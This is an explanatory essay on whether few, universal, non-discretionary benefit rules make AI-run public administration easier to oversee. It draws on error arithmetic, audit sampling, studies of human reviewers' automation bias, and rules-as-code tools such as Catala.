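# Whether simple universal rules make AI-run public administration easier to oversee

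## What the claim says and what its words mean

Public administration is the part of government that applies general laws to particular people. A benefit office decides who qualifies for a payment and how much they get, and a tax office decides who owes tax and how much. Governments have used computers for this work since the 1960s. More recently they have added artificial intelligence (AI), which can estimate risks from past cases, read documents and answer questions in ordinary language. Someone still has to check that a programme's decisions are lawful and correct, and fix them when they are not. This is oversight, and governments often do it badly. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a paper on AI in state and county welfare offices, cites Ben Green's 2022 survey of forty-one policies that require people to supervise government algorithms. Green found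 that such policies often fail to give the supervisors meaningful control.

The claim is that an AI administrator is easier to hold to account when its rules are few, apply to everyone and leave nothing to its judgement. For example, if an office pays every resident the same sum, it only has to know who is resident and where to send the money, and an inspector can check a payment with those facts alone. If payments depend on income, savings, household, health and effort to find work, the office has to establish all of these, and the inspector has to check each one because the software can get any of them wrong.

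In *UBI = freedom from welfare surveillance?*, the policy researcher Anna Dent (2020) comes close to stating the claim. Dent lists automated systems that had caused trouble: a Polish tool for profiling jobseekers that neither they nor staff could easily challenge, a Swedish system that wrongly stopped payments to thousands of people, and a Dutch fraud-detection system that the courts halted. Dent argues that none of these would exist under a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to every individual with no conditions on behaviour. The state would need a way to verify identity and, in some designs, the tax system it already has. This is an argument for abolishing decisions, which goes further than simplifying them. A reader could accept it and still doubt that a shorter means test would have prevented the Swedish error.

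### Simplicity, universality and the absence of discretion

The claim joins three properties that often occur together but need not. A rule is simple when it has few conditions and someone can settle each one by looking up a fact or counting. A payment is universal when it goes to everyone in a broad group, such as all residents or all children, whatever their income. The opposite is a means test, which makes the payment depend on income, savings or household resources. Discretion is the authority to choose between lawful outcomes when the rule does not fix the answer.

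Simple rules need not be universal. The Adam Smith Institute's *Welfare shouldn't be complicated* criticises the hundreds of mechanisms that treat some British benefit claimants differently from others. It suggests moving towards a negative income tax, under which people on low incomes receive money from the tax office instead of paying tax. Such a scheme could have very few rules, but what each person paid or received would depend entirely on their income.

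Dropping the means test does not guarantee simplicity either. In *The Administration of Universal Grants*, De Wispelaere and Stirton (2004) discuss the economist Tony Atkinson's "participation income", a proposal to pay people who work, study, care for relatives, do approved voluntary work, or cannot work because of illness or disability. Income does not affect who qualifies, but somebody must decide which courses and volunteering count, and then monitor whether people do them. De Wispelaere and Stirton conclude that the administrative burden does not fall in proportion as a scheme becomes more universal. A basic income in its pure form needs little administration, but a small political compromise can bring much of it back. Even with the pure form, an office must define who qualifies, find those people and get the money to them. *A disarmingly simple idea?* (De Wispelaere and Stirton, 2012)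 lists designing an effective oversight mechanism among the practical bottlenecks of a basic income, which counts against the expectation that universality makes oversight easy.

Rules that leave officials no discretion can still be very complicated. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that thousands of intersecting rules can be more than a person can follow, even when people wrote every one of them.

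Each property should save an inspector a different kind of work. Without a means test, the inspector has no income or savings figures to verify. Fewer conditions mean less code to read and less evidence to collect. If nobody has discretion, every case has a correct answer, so the inspector can work it out independently and compare it with the decision, rather than having to judge whether the reasons for the decision were good enough.

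Four British programmes show how two of these features, the means test and discretion, combine.

| | Rule largely fixes the award | Award depends on judgement or discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Not means-tested | State Pension | Personal Independence Payment (PIP) |
| Means-tested | Universal Credit | A discretionary hardship fund, such as the Welsh Discretionary Assistance Fund |

None of them fits its cell perfectly. The State Pension does not depend on income or savings, but a person normally needs ten qualifying years on their National Insurance record to get any pension and thirty-five to get the full amount. It is therefore only close to universal, and somebody has to keep that record accurate for decades.

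Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, dates from 2013 and was itself a simplification. According to the British Academy, the government meant it to merge several benefits and reduce bureaucracy, fraud and error. Software calculates the award from earnings, savings, rent and household make-up, but the benefit also has conditions about conduct. Human Rights Watch (2020) describes a father of three, "George S.", who cannot read or write and whom the government penalised for not submitting online proof that he was looking for work. He says his payments fell by half for months. Deciding whether a claimant has done enough to find a job requires a lot of judgement, whereas calculating the award requires little.

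PIP helps with the extra costs of disability, whatever the claimant's income. It is not fully universal, because only people whose condition limits them in specified ways can get it. An assessor matches the claimant to written descriptions of everyday tasks, such as preparing a meal, and each description is worth a fixed number of points. Two careful assessors can disagree about which description fits. This makes oversight difficult in much the same way as discretion does, though a lawyer might say that assessors have no discretion because the points determine the result. Hardship funds leave more to the discretion of officials, who consider an applicant's need and decide whether a grant is justified.

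If the claim holds, the State Pension should be the easiest of the four to oversee and the hardship fund the hardest. Consistent with this, official error statistics put Universal Credit's overpayment rate far above the State Pension's. Comparing Universal Credit with PIP is more informative, because it can help show whether the difficulty comes from testing people's means or from judging their circumstances.

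### What the software decides and what an inspector can see

"AI" covers systems that differ greatly in how closely people can examine them. Rystrøm and colleagues sort these systems into five classes by what each system allows officials, citizens and auditors to do. For benefit programmes, three broader classes are enough.

A rule-based system checks whether a claim meets conditions that people have written in advance, then calculates the amount. The eligibility platforms of several American states, including Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS, are examples. In principle an inspector can read every rule and recompute any case, and sometimes claimants can too. *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Frota, 2026) describes Portuguese online calculators that let people work out their entitlement from the same legal formula the administration uses. A rule can still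 be bad even if it is easy to read. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a rule that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment, which could deny benefits to women on maternity leave though it never mentions sex.

A simple law also doesn't guarantee software that an inspector can read. In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) examined two Dutch systems, one of which pays child benefit to parents of children under 18. That programme is close to what the claim recommends, since it covers a broad group, has few conditions and leaves most decisions to a computer. They found the decision rules "virtually untraceable". Even technical experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the process, because the software was old and its maintainers had added to it for years. The finding covers only two ageing systems in one country, and newly built software might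 avoid the problem.

A learned model takes its decision pattern from past cases. It usually produces a score or an estimate, which officials use to choose whom to investigate or pay. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, for example, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each factor a visible weight, so experts can see what raises a score. They can't see this in more complex models, so they have to feed in test cases and study the results. Visible weights may not help the people affected. Frota observes that households rarely know the formulas that estimate their poverty, and that Colombia kept the income parameters of its system, Sisbén, confidential. Unlike rule-based systems, learned models make predictions, so some of their answers will be wrong even when the software works as its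 makers intended.

Language-model agents are the newest kind. They read documents and carry out multi-step tasks in ordinary language, and are usually built on a general model that an outside company trained. Their operators determine how much they can decide. An agent might summarise a medical report, ask a claimant for a missing payslip or, in principle, settle the claim. An inspector can see the input documents, the result and a log of the steps between, but a language model's explanation of its answer may not match how it reached that answer. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that overseers will have to watch agents while they work, because checking finished decisions will not be enough. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which only answered questions, had already given business owners unlawful advice, including that employers could take a share of their workers' tips.

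One programme may use all three kinds of system, with an agent reading the forms, a rule-based system calculating the award and a learned model picking claims for a fraud check. Much of the case for simple rules is that a simple enough rule needs only the rule-based system, so the programme becomes easier to oversee largely because it contains less AI.

As of late 2026, AI in public administration mostly assists officials, flags cases and does calculations. Where computers decide cases alone, they generally follow written rules. Zouridis and colleagues report that computers decided 77 percent of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90 percent of the country's 11 million annual tax returns, while officials handled cases that looked risky or lacked data. The American federal government began an inventory in 2023 that collected more than 1,000 uses of AI. *AGI, Governments, and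 Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) found that most of these uses processed data or supported human decisions, and that none were agents completing varied and complex tasks by themselves. In June 2026, Rystrøm and colleagues still described agents in government as in their infancy. Their example is Bürokratt, an Estonian chatbot being converted into a system that can query state databases for citizens. The European Union's duties for high-risk AI, which cover software that assesses eligibility for public assistance, do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on allocating humanitarian aid.

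### Where the idea comes from

Concern about who really decides a benefit claim is older than AI. In 1980 the American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that the routines of welfare workers and other officials who deal directly with the public become the policy, because these officials have to interpret rules under pressure and uncertainty. In his account, policy is "made in the crowded offices and daily encounters of street-level workers". Legislatures, superiors and courts spent much of the twentieth century trying to restrain such officials.

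Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, described how computers took over officials' work, using the Dutch student grant as their main case. Officials once assessed each student personally. They sometimes estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and a girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. After seeing a student arrive by car, the head of the department decided that anyone with a car could pay for an education. Mechanisation began in the mid-1960s. To automate one step, the agency had to standardise the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials did little except accept or reject what the computer proposed. A 1986 statute then set out the assessment in detail, and the remaining staff mainly typed in forms. In this case, simple handling resulted partly from automation, because the agency reshaped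 its rules until a machine could apply them.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved in the process to the people who turn statutes into software, who have to choose definitions, settle vague terms and decide which databases to link. The designers of the student-grant system wrote one reading of the travel-expense rules into its algorithm, and an administrative court rejected that reading. Their account partly supports the claim, because an inspector can examine one program instead of the work of hundreds of caseworkers. But a designer's mistake also affects every case to which the same line of code applies. In 2020 Zouridis and colleagues added data analysts to the list of people with this hidden discretion, because they look for patterns in the records and suggest whom to check or nudge.

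Advocates of universal benefits have made related arguments. The economist John Kay, in *The basics of basic income* (2017), calls administrative savings the "more mundane" argument for a basic income, compared with hopes about technology and the end of pointless jobs. Fayyad, in *Universal programs are much easier to administer than means-tested ones*, makes the administrative case for American welfare. Santens, in *The Universality Argument for Basic Income*, adds that any test will wrongly exclude some people in need and wrongly pay others. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that the algorithm in an automated cash programme in Jordan missed people because their hardships did not fit its model of poverty, and urged a move toward universal social protection.

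These writers care mainly about cost, stigma and people who go without. They treat easier inspection of the programme as a side benefit at most, so their evidence bears on the claim only indirectly. The newer debate about universal payments in an economy run by AI hardly addresses inspection. For example, *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares the main proposals by how much control over capital each would give to citizens.

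Other writers expect AI to take over the decisions that the claim would abolish. Earlier scholarship advised governments to let AI act alone only where a task is clear, repeatable and fairly simple. Bullock and colleagues think this advice will no longer apply once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems that match or beat the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They expect that handing most government decisions to such systems would then become the default. They also think crude rule-following causes unfairness. They argue that the American tax agency's automated audits fall on low-income families who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit because those returns are simple enough for rule-based software to process.

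The main opposing view builds on this expectation. It holds that if AI can make intricate rules manageable, as Bullock and colleagues suggest it could, governments can keep means tests and individual judgement and use AI to check the results. On this view, simplifying the rules would sacrifice attention to people's circumstances to reduce oversight work that better software could reduce anyway.

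## What oversight consists of and how to measure the work

A government can simplify a programme, or keep it complicated and use AI to check it. Comparing these options requires knowing what oversight consists of and roughly how to add up the work involved. Oversight has five parts: checking the rule and the code, checking facts, reviewing judgements, handling appeals, and watching for systemic faults. A simpler rule reduces some of these much more than others.

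### The five parts

An inspector checks the rule and the code by comparing the program with the law it is supposed to apply and running it on test cases with known answers. An office has to do this for each version of the program, however many people the program pays. But someone has to check the facts of each case, such as whether a claimant lives at the recorded address or earns the recorded wage, and a claimant's address or wage can change a month later.

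Judgements take longer to review than flat payments, which an inspector can recompute with one look at each case. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Colorado's unemployment insurance office. Adjudicators there decide whether someone who has left a job qualifies for payments, and they often have to ask the worker or the employer further questions. The researchers tested an AI tool that drafted those questions. They had no agreed standard for a good set of questions, so they had six senior and quality-assurance staff compare pairs of drafts and choose the better one, without knowing who or what had written them. A trial built on 200 claims needed 1,598 of these comparisons.

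In Colorado, either the claimant or the former employer can appeal a decision, and an administrative law judge then holds a hearing.

Watching for systemic faults means looking across cases for a mistake that affects many of them in the same way. For example, a jump in refusals after a software update might be a sign of a systemic fault, even if no single file looks odd.

For a flat payment to all residents, most of the saving is in facts and judgements, and the code still needs checking.

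### Adding the parts up

For a single year, the total is roughly:

W = F + N × (s × c + a × r)

W is the total oversight work, in staff hours. F is the fixed number of hours spent checking the rule and code and watching for systemic faults. N is the number of cases. Staff check a share s of them, and c is the average time per check, covering both facts and judgements. People appeal a share a of the cases, and r is the average time per appeal. The formula leaves out the work of cleaning up after a systemic fault, because that work is rare and can be very large, so a yearly average would be a poor guide to it.

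Large programmes take less work to oversee per case because the fixed work, F, is spread over more cases. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that one evaluation of a whole AI system can often serve many decisions, so the work of oversight can grow more slowly than the number of decisions. This holds only while the system stays the same. The paper therefore proposes a legal test for when updating an AI system amounts to amending the rule it applies, in which case the agency would have to go through a new process. An office that relies on an outside company's language model could face that question with every new version, whereas a short written program changes mainly when the law does. Each use of AI also needs some fixed work of its own, and American federal agencies listed 3,611 uses in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact".

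A payment to every resident has more cases (a larger N) than a payment to poor residents, so it would need more oversight if nothing else changed. Universality saves work only if each check or appeal takes less work, or a smaller share of cases needs one, by enough to outweigh the increase in N.

### How extra conditions add errors

Suppose a payment has three conditions, such as age, identity and residence, and the office gets each of them wrong in 0.2% of cases. A case is right only if the office gets all three right, and the chance of that is 0.998 × 0.998 × 0.998, or about 99.4%. About 0.6% of cases are therefore wrong, or 6,000 in a million.

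Now add five conditions that are harder to establish: earnings, savings, rent, household membership and fitness for work. Suppose the office gets each of these wrong in 3% of cases. The chance that it gets all eight conditions right is 0.998³ × 0.97⁵, or about 85.4%. About 14.6% of cases are now wrong, or 146,000 in a million.

Most of the increase in errors comes from the five new conditions being harder to establish. If they had been as easy as the first three, only about 1.6% of cases would be wrong. This suggests that a government can keep several conditions that a clerk can look up, and gains most by dropping the ones that are hard to establish.

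Multiplying the chances together assumes that a mistake about one condition doesn't change the chance of a mistake about another. Real mistakes often cluster. An office that doesn't know a partner has moved in may have the household, the earnings and the rent all wrong. When mistakes cluster, the same number of them affects fewer cases. If all the mistakes fell on the same people, only 3% of cases would be wrong under the eight-condition rule. If no two fell on the same person, 15.6% would be. The equivalent range for the three-condition rule is 0.2% to 0.6%. So if the assumed error rates are about right, the share of wrong cases is at least five times higher under the eight-condition rule, however the mistakes cluster.

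Mistakes can also be correlated across claimants, such as when one faulty data feed reports the wrong wage for thousands of them. The long-run average number of mistakes might not change, but a bad year would be much worse. Counting a payment's conditions can't reveal this risk, which is also present in a payment with three conditions.

### Audit sampling

No office can recheck millions of cases by hand, so auditors thoroughly check a random sample and infer the error rate for the whole programme. The sample has to be random because cases that look suspicious or draw complaints are not typical.

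An auditor can calculate the sample size with a standard formula, n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e², where p is the expected share of wrong cases, e is the margin of error the auditor will accept, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. To estimate an error rate of 10% to within one percentage point, an auditor needs about 3,460 cases. The formula does not include the number of conditions in a rule, so a rule with three conditions and a rule with forty need the same sample if both go wrong in 10% of cases. Complexity therefore adds work to each check without increasing the number of checks.

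British benefit reviews show what one check can involve. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the main British benefits, reviewed 13,043 claims for its 2026 fraud and error statistics, or about 0.05% of those in payment. According to DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026), a reviewer first gathers information about the claimant from various official systems and looks for discrepancies. The reviewer then checks whether officials processed the claim correctly, and usually interviews the claimant by telephone, using a detailed set of questions. If something suggests fraud, a trained investigator takes over. For every means-tested benefit where earnings and savings affect the award, DWP also requires statements from all the claimant's bank accounts for the period under review, which it doesn't need for State Pension reviews.

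Auditors also waste more preparation on complicated programmes. DWP abandons a sampled case if, for example, the claim has ended or another team has recently looked at it. It dropped about 6 State Pension cases for every 100 it reviewed, compared with about 19 each for Universal Credit and PIP.

A simple rule will usually have a lower error rate, which changes how many cases auditors need to sample. If 0.6% of cases are wrong, a sample of about 230 is enough to estimate the rate to within one percentage point, but that margin is too wide to distinguish a rate of 0.6% from one of 1.5%. Estimating the 0.6% rate to within a tenth of its value would take about 64,000 cases. Most auditors would probably settle for knowing that the rate is low.

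Auditors also use samples to discover faults nobody knew about. If a fault affects one case in 1,000, an auditor needs to sample about 3,000 random cases to reduce the chance of drawing no affected case to below 5% (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.0497). A fault that affects everyone can be found in the first case, but only if the reviewer can recognise it, and a reviewer who misreads the law in the same way as the programmer will miss it in every case.

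By the same arithmetic, DWP's sample of 3,998 Universal Credit claims had about a 98% chance of including at least one case of a one-in-1,000 fault. Its sample of 1,496 State Pension claims had about a 78% chance, although such a fault in the State Pension would affect more than 10,000 people. A low error rate is a sensible reason to sample less, but a smaller sample is more likely to miss rare faults. Sampling is also slow. DWP's analysts get the final data four or five months after the last interviews begin, and need about two more months to prepare the statistics.

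DWP's reviewers do not re-examine the Work Capability Assessment, which decides whether illness or disability limits a claimant's ability to work. About 2 million households on Universal Credit receive an extra amount that depends on this assessment, and DWP thinks that measuring this element would have revealed about £610 million of further overpayments. Reviewers also do not assess whether officials followed the right procedure when a claimant failed to look for work. If officials have already imposed a penalty, the reviewer checks only that the software applied it correctly to the award. The error rate for Universal Credit therefore omits some of the decisions that need most judgement and largely covers the parts that are easier to check.

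The sample also excludes people whose claims DWP refused. DWP argues that this makes little difference to its totals. If refused PIP claimants had the same error rate as people in payment, underpayments would rise by £8.4 million. If everyone refused had appealed and won as often as actual appellants do, a worst case that DWP calls implausible, the rise would be £304.8 million. People who appeal probably have the strongest cases, so the true figure is likely to be well below that.

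The formula can now be applied, again with illustrative numbers, to the two programmes from the earlier example. Each has a million cases, of which 3,460 are audited. Suppose a check takes half an hour under the simple rule and three hours under the complicated one. Suppose also that one in ten people with a wrong decision appeals, that nobody else does, and that an appeal takes eight hours.

| Staff hours per year, before fixed costs | Three conditions | Eight conditions |
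|---|---|---|
| Audit checks | 1,730 | 10,380 |
| Appeals | 4,800 | about 117,000 |
| Total | 6,530 | about 127,000 |

The audit accounts for a small part of the difference. The audit's size doesn't depend on the number of cases, whereas appeals rise with both the number of cases and the error rate. If these proportions are roughly realistic, a simple rule saves work mainly by giving people less to dispute. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI-assisted case review for American food assistance. To save as much work, such review would have to prevent wrong decisions, not just make each audit check quicker.

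### Inspection and complaints

Audits and appeals are examples of two general ways to supervise an agency. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes both in explaining how the American Congress oversees the executive branch. In a "police patrol", Congress examines some of an agency's work on its own initiative to look for violations. With a "fire alarm", it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups challenge the agency's decisions, and steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress prefers fire alarms, partly because other people then do much of the work of finding violations. Congress could therefore be doing its duty even when it did little visible patrolling.

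In the formula, s × c is the patrol and a × r is the alarm. The formula counts only staff hours, so it understates the time complaints take. It leaves out the time claimants spend finding the mistake, collecting evidence and waiting.

Universal rules improve oversight mainly by making it easier for people to complain when something goes wrong. If every adult should receive the same sum on the same day, anyone can see that a payment is late or short, and can check with a neighbour. Someone whose award depends on last month's earnings, a rent limit and a partner's savings may have no idea whether it is right. Few complaints about such a benefit might mean that it works well, or that claimants cannot recognise errors. A universal payment also reaches people with more time, money and political influence than the typical claimant of a means-tested benefit, and some of them will complain effectively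 on behalf of everyone.

Even when the rules are universal, complaints miss some errors. People rarely report overpayments, including payments that continue after the recipient has died. Someone missing from the population register may know they are owed a payment but be unable to prove who they are. If the program underpays everyone by the same amount, people will not notice by comparing payments with their neighbours unless the correct amount is public.

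Simplicity helps inspection more than universality does, because the work of checking a case depends on how many difficult facts and judgements it involves. The participation income in the previous section, for example, has no means test but would still take a lot of work to inspect. Even a universal payment needs some inspection to find the overpayments and duplicate records that no complaint will reveal.

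### Whether human reviewers catch the mistakes

The calculations so far hold only if reviewers recognise every wrong decision they examine. If they recognise only half, an audit that finds a 5% error rate means the true rate is 10%. Reviewers would also need to check about 6,000 cases instead of 3,000 to be 95% sure of noticing a fault that affects one case in 1,000.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys oversight policies and gives reasons to expect that human reviewers will miss many mistakes. Green reviewed experiments on people working with algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask. They defer to bad advice and override good advice. Green thinks the policies can also do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who signs off its results. Green instead proposes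 institutional oversight, in which an agency must first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed human checks work. The public would then review that case before the agency could go ahead.

Recent experiments mostly support Green on the first point. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profits in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance. Some worked alone, while others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers had set in advance. On the questions where the chatbot was sometimes wrong, caseworkers working alone got 38% right, while those who saw a wrong suggestion got about 18.5% right. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, where they cut accuracy by about two-thirds. The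 caseworkers were almost unable to judge how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between their estimates and its real accuracy was 0.04.

The suggestions still helped on average, raising accuracy from 49% to about 70%. But caseworkers also ignored a lot of good advice, getting only 65% of the hard questions right when every suggestion was correct. The caseworkers were advisers who cover many programmes, not officials who decide claims, and more than a third failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept the inattentive ones in their main results because they thought real offices have the same problem.

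They also found that caseworkers did worse when the right answer depended on the client's characteristics, such as whether age or disability let the client deduct medical travel costs. Only four of the 45 questions tested this, so the evidence is weak, but it fits the idea that each extra condition in a rule makes both the reviewer and the software more likely to make mistakes.

Reviewers in other fields fail in similar ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI's mistakes less often when a correction took extra effort. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab asked bank and personnel staff in Italy and Germany to make lending and hiring decisions with AI advice. They followed the advice just as often whether or not the system was programmed to be fair, according to *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction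 on discrimination* (2025). *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites Sele and Chugunova's finding that human monitors were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations. This matters for benefits because governments often promise that a person has the last word. The public register entry for Avola, a Dutch tool that helps caseworkers decide benefit claims, makes this promise. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) points out that the safeguard fails whenever the caseworker does not recognise the error, and an eligible person may then get nothing.

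Other studies find that people resist the software. *How do human child welfare workers respond to machine generated risk scores* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded the rest. When they disagreed with a score, they explained the difference away, for instance by saying the algorithm put too much weight on the past. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that judges often override algorithmic advice but only some do better than the algorithm. A reviewer who overrides often is therefore not necessarily a good check.

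The evidence is more encouraging for experts doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's answer too much, and four that did not. All four used experts on realistic tasks, and where similar studies did find the bias, it was much weaker. Many of the other studies used paid online workers who had no stake in what they were judging. Training and instructions can also help. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when researchers encouraged them to question the AI's recommendation. But the Los Angeles caseworkers did badly even though they were also professionals and their questions were drawn from errors in a real programme.

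Experts working with a machine may do no better than they would alone. In the Colorado trial, all eight adjudicators called the AI tool useful and said they had to edit its drafts. But Magesh and colleagues found no clear improvement in the quality of the adjudicators' questions, and the average time saved was four seconds, which could easily be chance. Staff satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether a review process works.

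*Beyond accuracy* (2026) notes that human oversight depends partly on which of a system's outputs reach a reviewer. Even an excellent reviewer can't correct a wrong decision that the software marks as safe and sends straight to payment. Random audits guard against this because the software doesn't choose the sample.

A simple rule can avoid some of these problems because a reviewer can work out the right answer before looking at the machine's. For a flat payment, a second program written by another team could do the same for every case. The order matters because many caseworkers in Los Angeles accepted wrong suggestions on the screen even for easy questions, which most answered correctly on their own.

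## Writing the rule and checking the code that applies it

Asking two teams to write the same program helps catch mistakes only if they make different ones. Both teams start from the same legal text, and if it is unclear, they may misread it in the same way. An inspector therefore has to check how people turned the law into a program, as well as the program's results.

### From legal text to program

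CalFresh, California's version of the American food assistance programme SNAP, has a rule that looks easy to code. A household is ineligible if its gross income exceeds a limit that depends on its size. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) describe a person in San Diego County who lived alone and lost CalFresh under this rule. The limit was $2,082, and the person's income was $2,678.41, made up of $728.11 in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment insurance.

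A programmer can compare income with the limit in one line of code, but someone first has to decide what counts as income. If unemployment insurance did not count, the same person would have been far below the limit. Someone also has to define a household and decide which month a late payment belongs to. The code looks equally precise whether these choices are right or wrong.

Trained lawyers differ in how they turn law into code. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, cites work by Witt and colleagues, who had legally trained people code parts of the Australian Copyright Act. The coders' versions diverged unless they had first agreed on the key terms. Bae also cites a study of Italy's electoral law in which applying competing readings to the 2022 results changed which deputies were elected.

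Somebody then has to keep the code up to date. Bae calculated that applying the previous year's law would change the tax by 1% or more on half of American income tax returns. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an open-source tax program whose developers failed to update it correctly for new legislation. Benefit offices have the same trouble. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) quotes an American state official who described changing the code in old eligibility systems as "a scramble". No American government agency published its eligibility code as open source at the time, so outsiders could not check how agencies had interpreted the law when writing it.

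Coding mistakes add up across rules just as factual mistakes add up across conditions. If coders get one rule in 100 wrong, a program with ten rules has about a 90% chance of having every rule coded correctly, and a program with 66 rules has about a 50% chance.

Early American systems went wrong on a much larger scale. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron described the benefits system that Colorado launched in 2004. Programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it, and it made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. One rule denied public health insurance to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in the law. The system also made caseworkers ask applicants whether they were beggars, which no law required. Citron argued that the programmers in effect made new policy without the public procedure that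 rule changes normally require. These old cases involved ordinary rule-based software, so they show that readable rules offer little protection if nobody compares them with the law.

### Choosing the tests

Each yes-or-no condition in a rule doubles the number of combinations, so three conditions give 8 and twenty give 1,048,576. A computer can run a million cases in minutes, but someone has to know the right answer to each. If a lawyer needed five minutes per case, working out the answers for a twenty-condition rule would take about 87,000 hours.

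Real systems need far fewer tests because most conditions do not interact. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) examines 95 models that the Dutch government uses to tell people which environmental permits they need. The models contain 66 rules on average, but about 90% of the rules test a single condition.

One of these models determines whether the owner of a planned wind turbine must notify the authorities. The duty applies only if the turbine generates electricity, has a rotor wider than two metres, is not part of a wind farm of three or more turbines, and stands outside the North Sea. These four conditions give 16 combinations, and the duty applies in one of them. Five tests cover the rule well. In one test every condition holds, and in each of the other four a different single condition fails. By the same method, a rule with twenty such conditions needs 21 tests.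 Tests chosen at random would be much worse, because a program that always returned "no duty" would be right for 15 of the 16 combinations.

The method assumes that each condition works separately. Where conditions might interact, testers can cover every pair, and eight well-chosen tests are enough for twenty yes-or-no conditions. But testing pairs can miss a mistake in a rule of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B", because the mistake may appear only when all three have particular values. An exception to an exception therefore takes more testing than an extra condition that stands alone.

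Code that compares amounts of money needs boundary tests, which check the result on either side of a threshold. CalFresh disqualified applicants who lived alone if their income was more than $2,082.00, so someone with exactly $2,082.00 met the limit and someone with one cent more did not. If a programmer wrote "at least" instead of "more than", only the test at exactly $2,082.00 would expose the mistake, and a tester who tried a hundred typical incomes would probably miss it.

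Some thresholds do not appear in the text. The American tax code lets people deduct up to $40,000 of state and local taxes. The cap falls by 30 cents for each dollar of income above $500,000, but never below $10,000. It therefore stops falling at an income of $600,000, a figure the tester has to work out. A boundary test proves that the program is right at the point tested. Where the formula between two thresholds is a straight line, correct results at both ends are good evidence that the program is also right in between.

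These tests need someone who knows the correct answer, and for a complicated tax return that can require a professional. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) proposes comparing related cases instead. For example, a tester can enter two taxpayers who are identical except that one is blind. American law gives blind people an extra deduction, so the program is wrong if it charges the blind taxpayer more. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) extends the idea to several cases at once, for instance by requiring that people in the same tax bracket face the same rate.

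Comparing a program's results for two taxpayers can prove it wrong without anyone knowing the right answer, but it can't prove the program right, because one that overcharges both by $500 will pass. Means tests also make good comparisons harder to find. Under a benefit with a strict income limit, the law can require that someone who earns a dollar more end up poorer, so a check can't assume that this result is an error. For a flat universal payment, the check is simply that any two residents receive the same amount.

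Every test also depends on somebody's reading of the law. Bae measured how much this matters for a program that applies Korean rules on which companies count as small or medium-sized. Bae compared the program's answers with what listed companies had said about their own status in 10,901 annual reports, rather than with an expert's answers. At first, the program's answers matched 83–86% of the reports. It had left out a temporary provision in the small print of an amendment, and adding this raised the match to 89–90%. A tester who had overlooked the same provision would have marked the first version as correct.

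The companies' reports are also an imperfect standard, since companies can misread the law or have reasons to prefer one status. A benefit office could use appeal decisions in the same way, though appeals over-represent disputed cases.

### What Catala can prove

Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko introduced a programming language for law in *Catala* (2021). Statutes tend to give a general rule first and its exceptions later, sometimes many pages later. In an ordinary programming language, the coder has to gather the rule and its exceptions into one block, so an inspector may struggle to tell which line comes from which article. In Catala, the coder writes the code for each article directly beneath it and marks which rule each exception modifies. The language then determines whether the rule or an exception applies. If two exceptions of equal rank apply to the same case,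 the program reports an error instead of choosing between them.

Catala's designers also proved that the main step in translating Catala into ordinary code is correct, so the running program does what the Catala text describes. The proof does not cover whether the Catala text matches the statute. A lawyer still has to read the two side by side, which the layout makes much easier.

Recoding a law can expose mistakes in existing software, although accounts of Catala's best-known example differ. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), coding the French family benefits in Catala revealed a fault in the software the benefits agency uses. Bae reports that Catala's results matched the official simulator and that a rule was missing from OpenFisca, an open-source model of the tax and benefit system. The French public finance administration has since coded parts of its tax law in Catala, according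 to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

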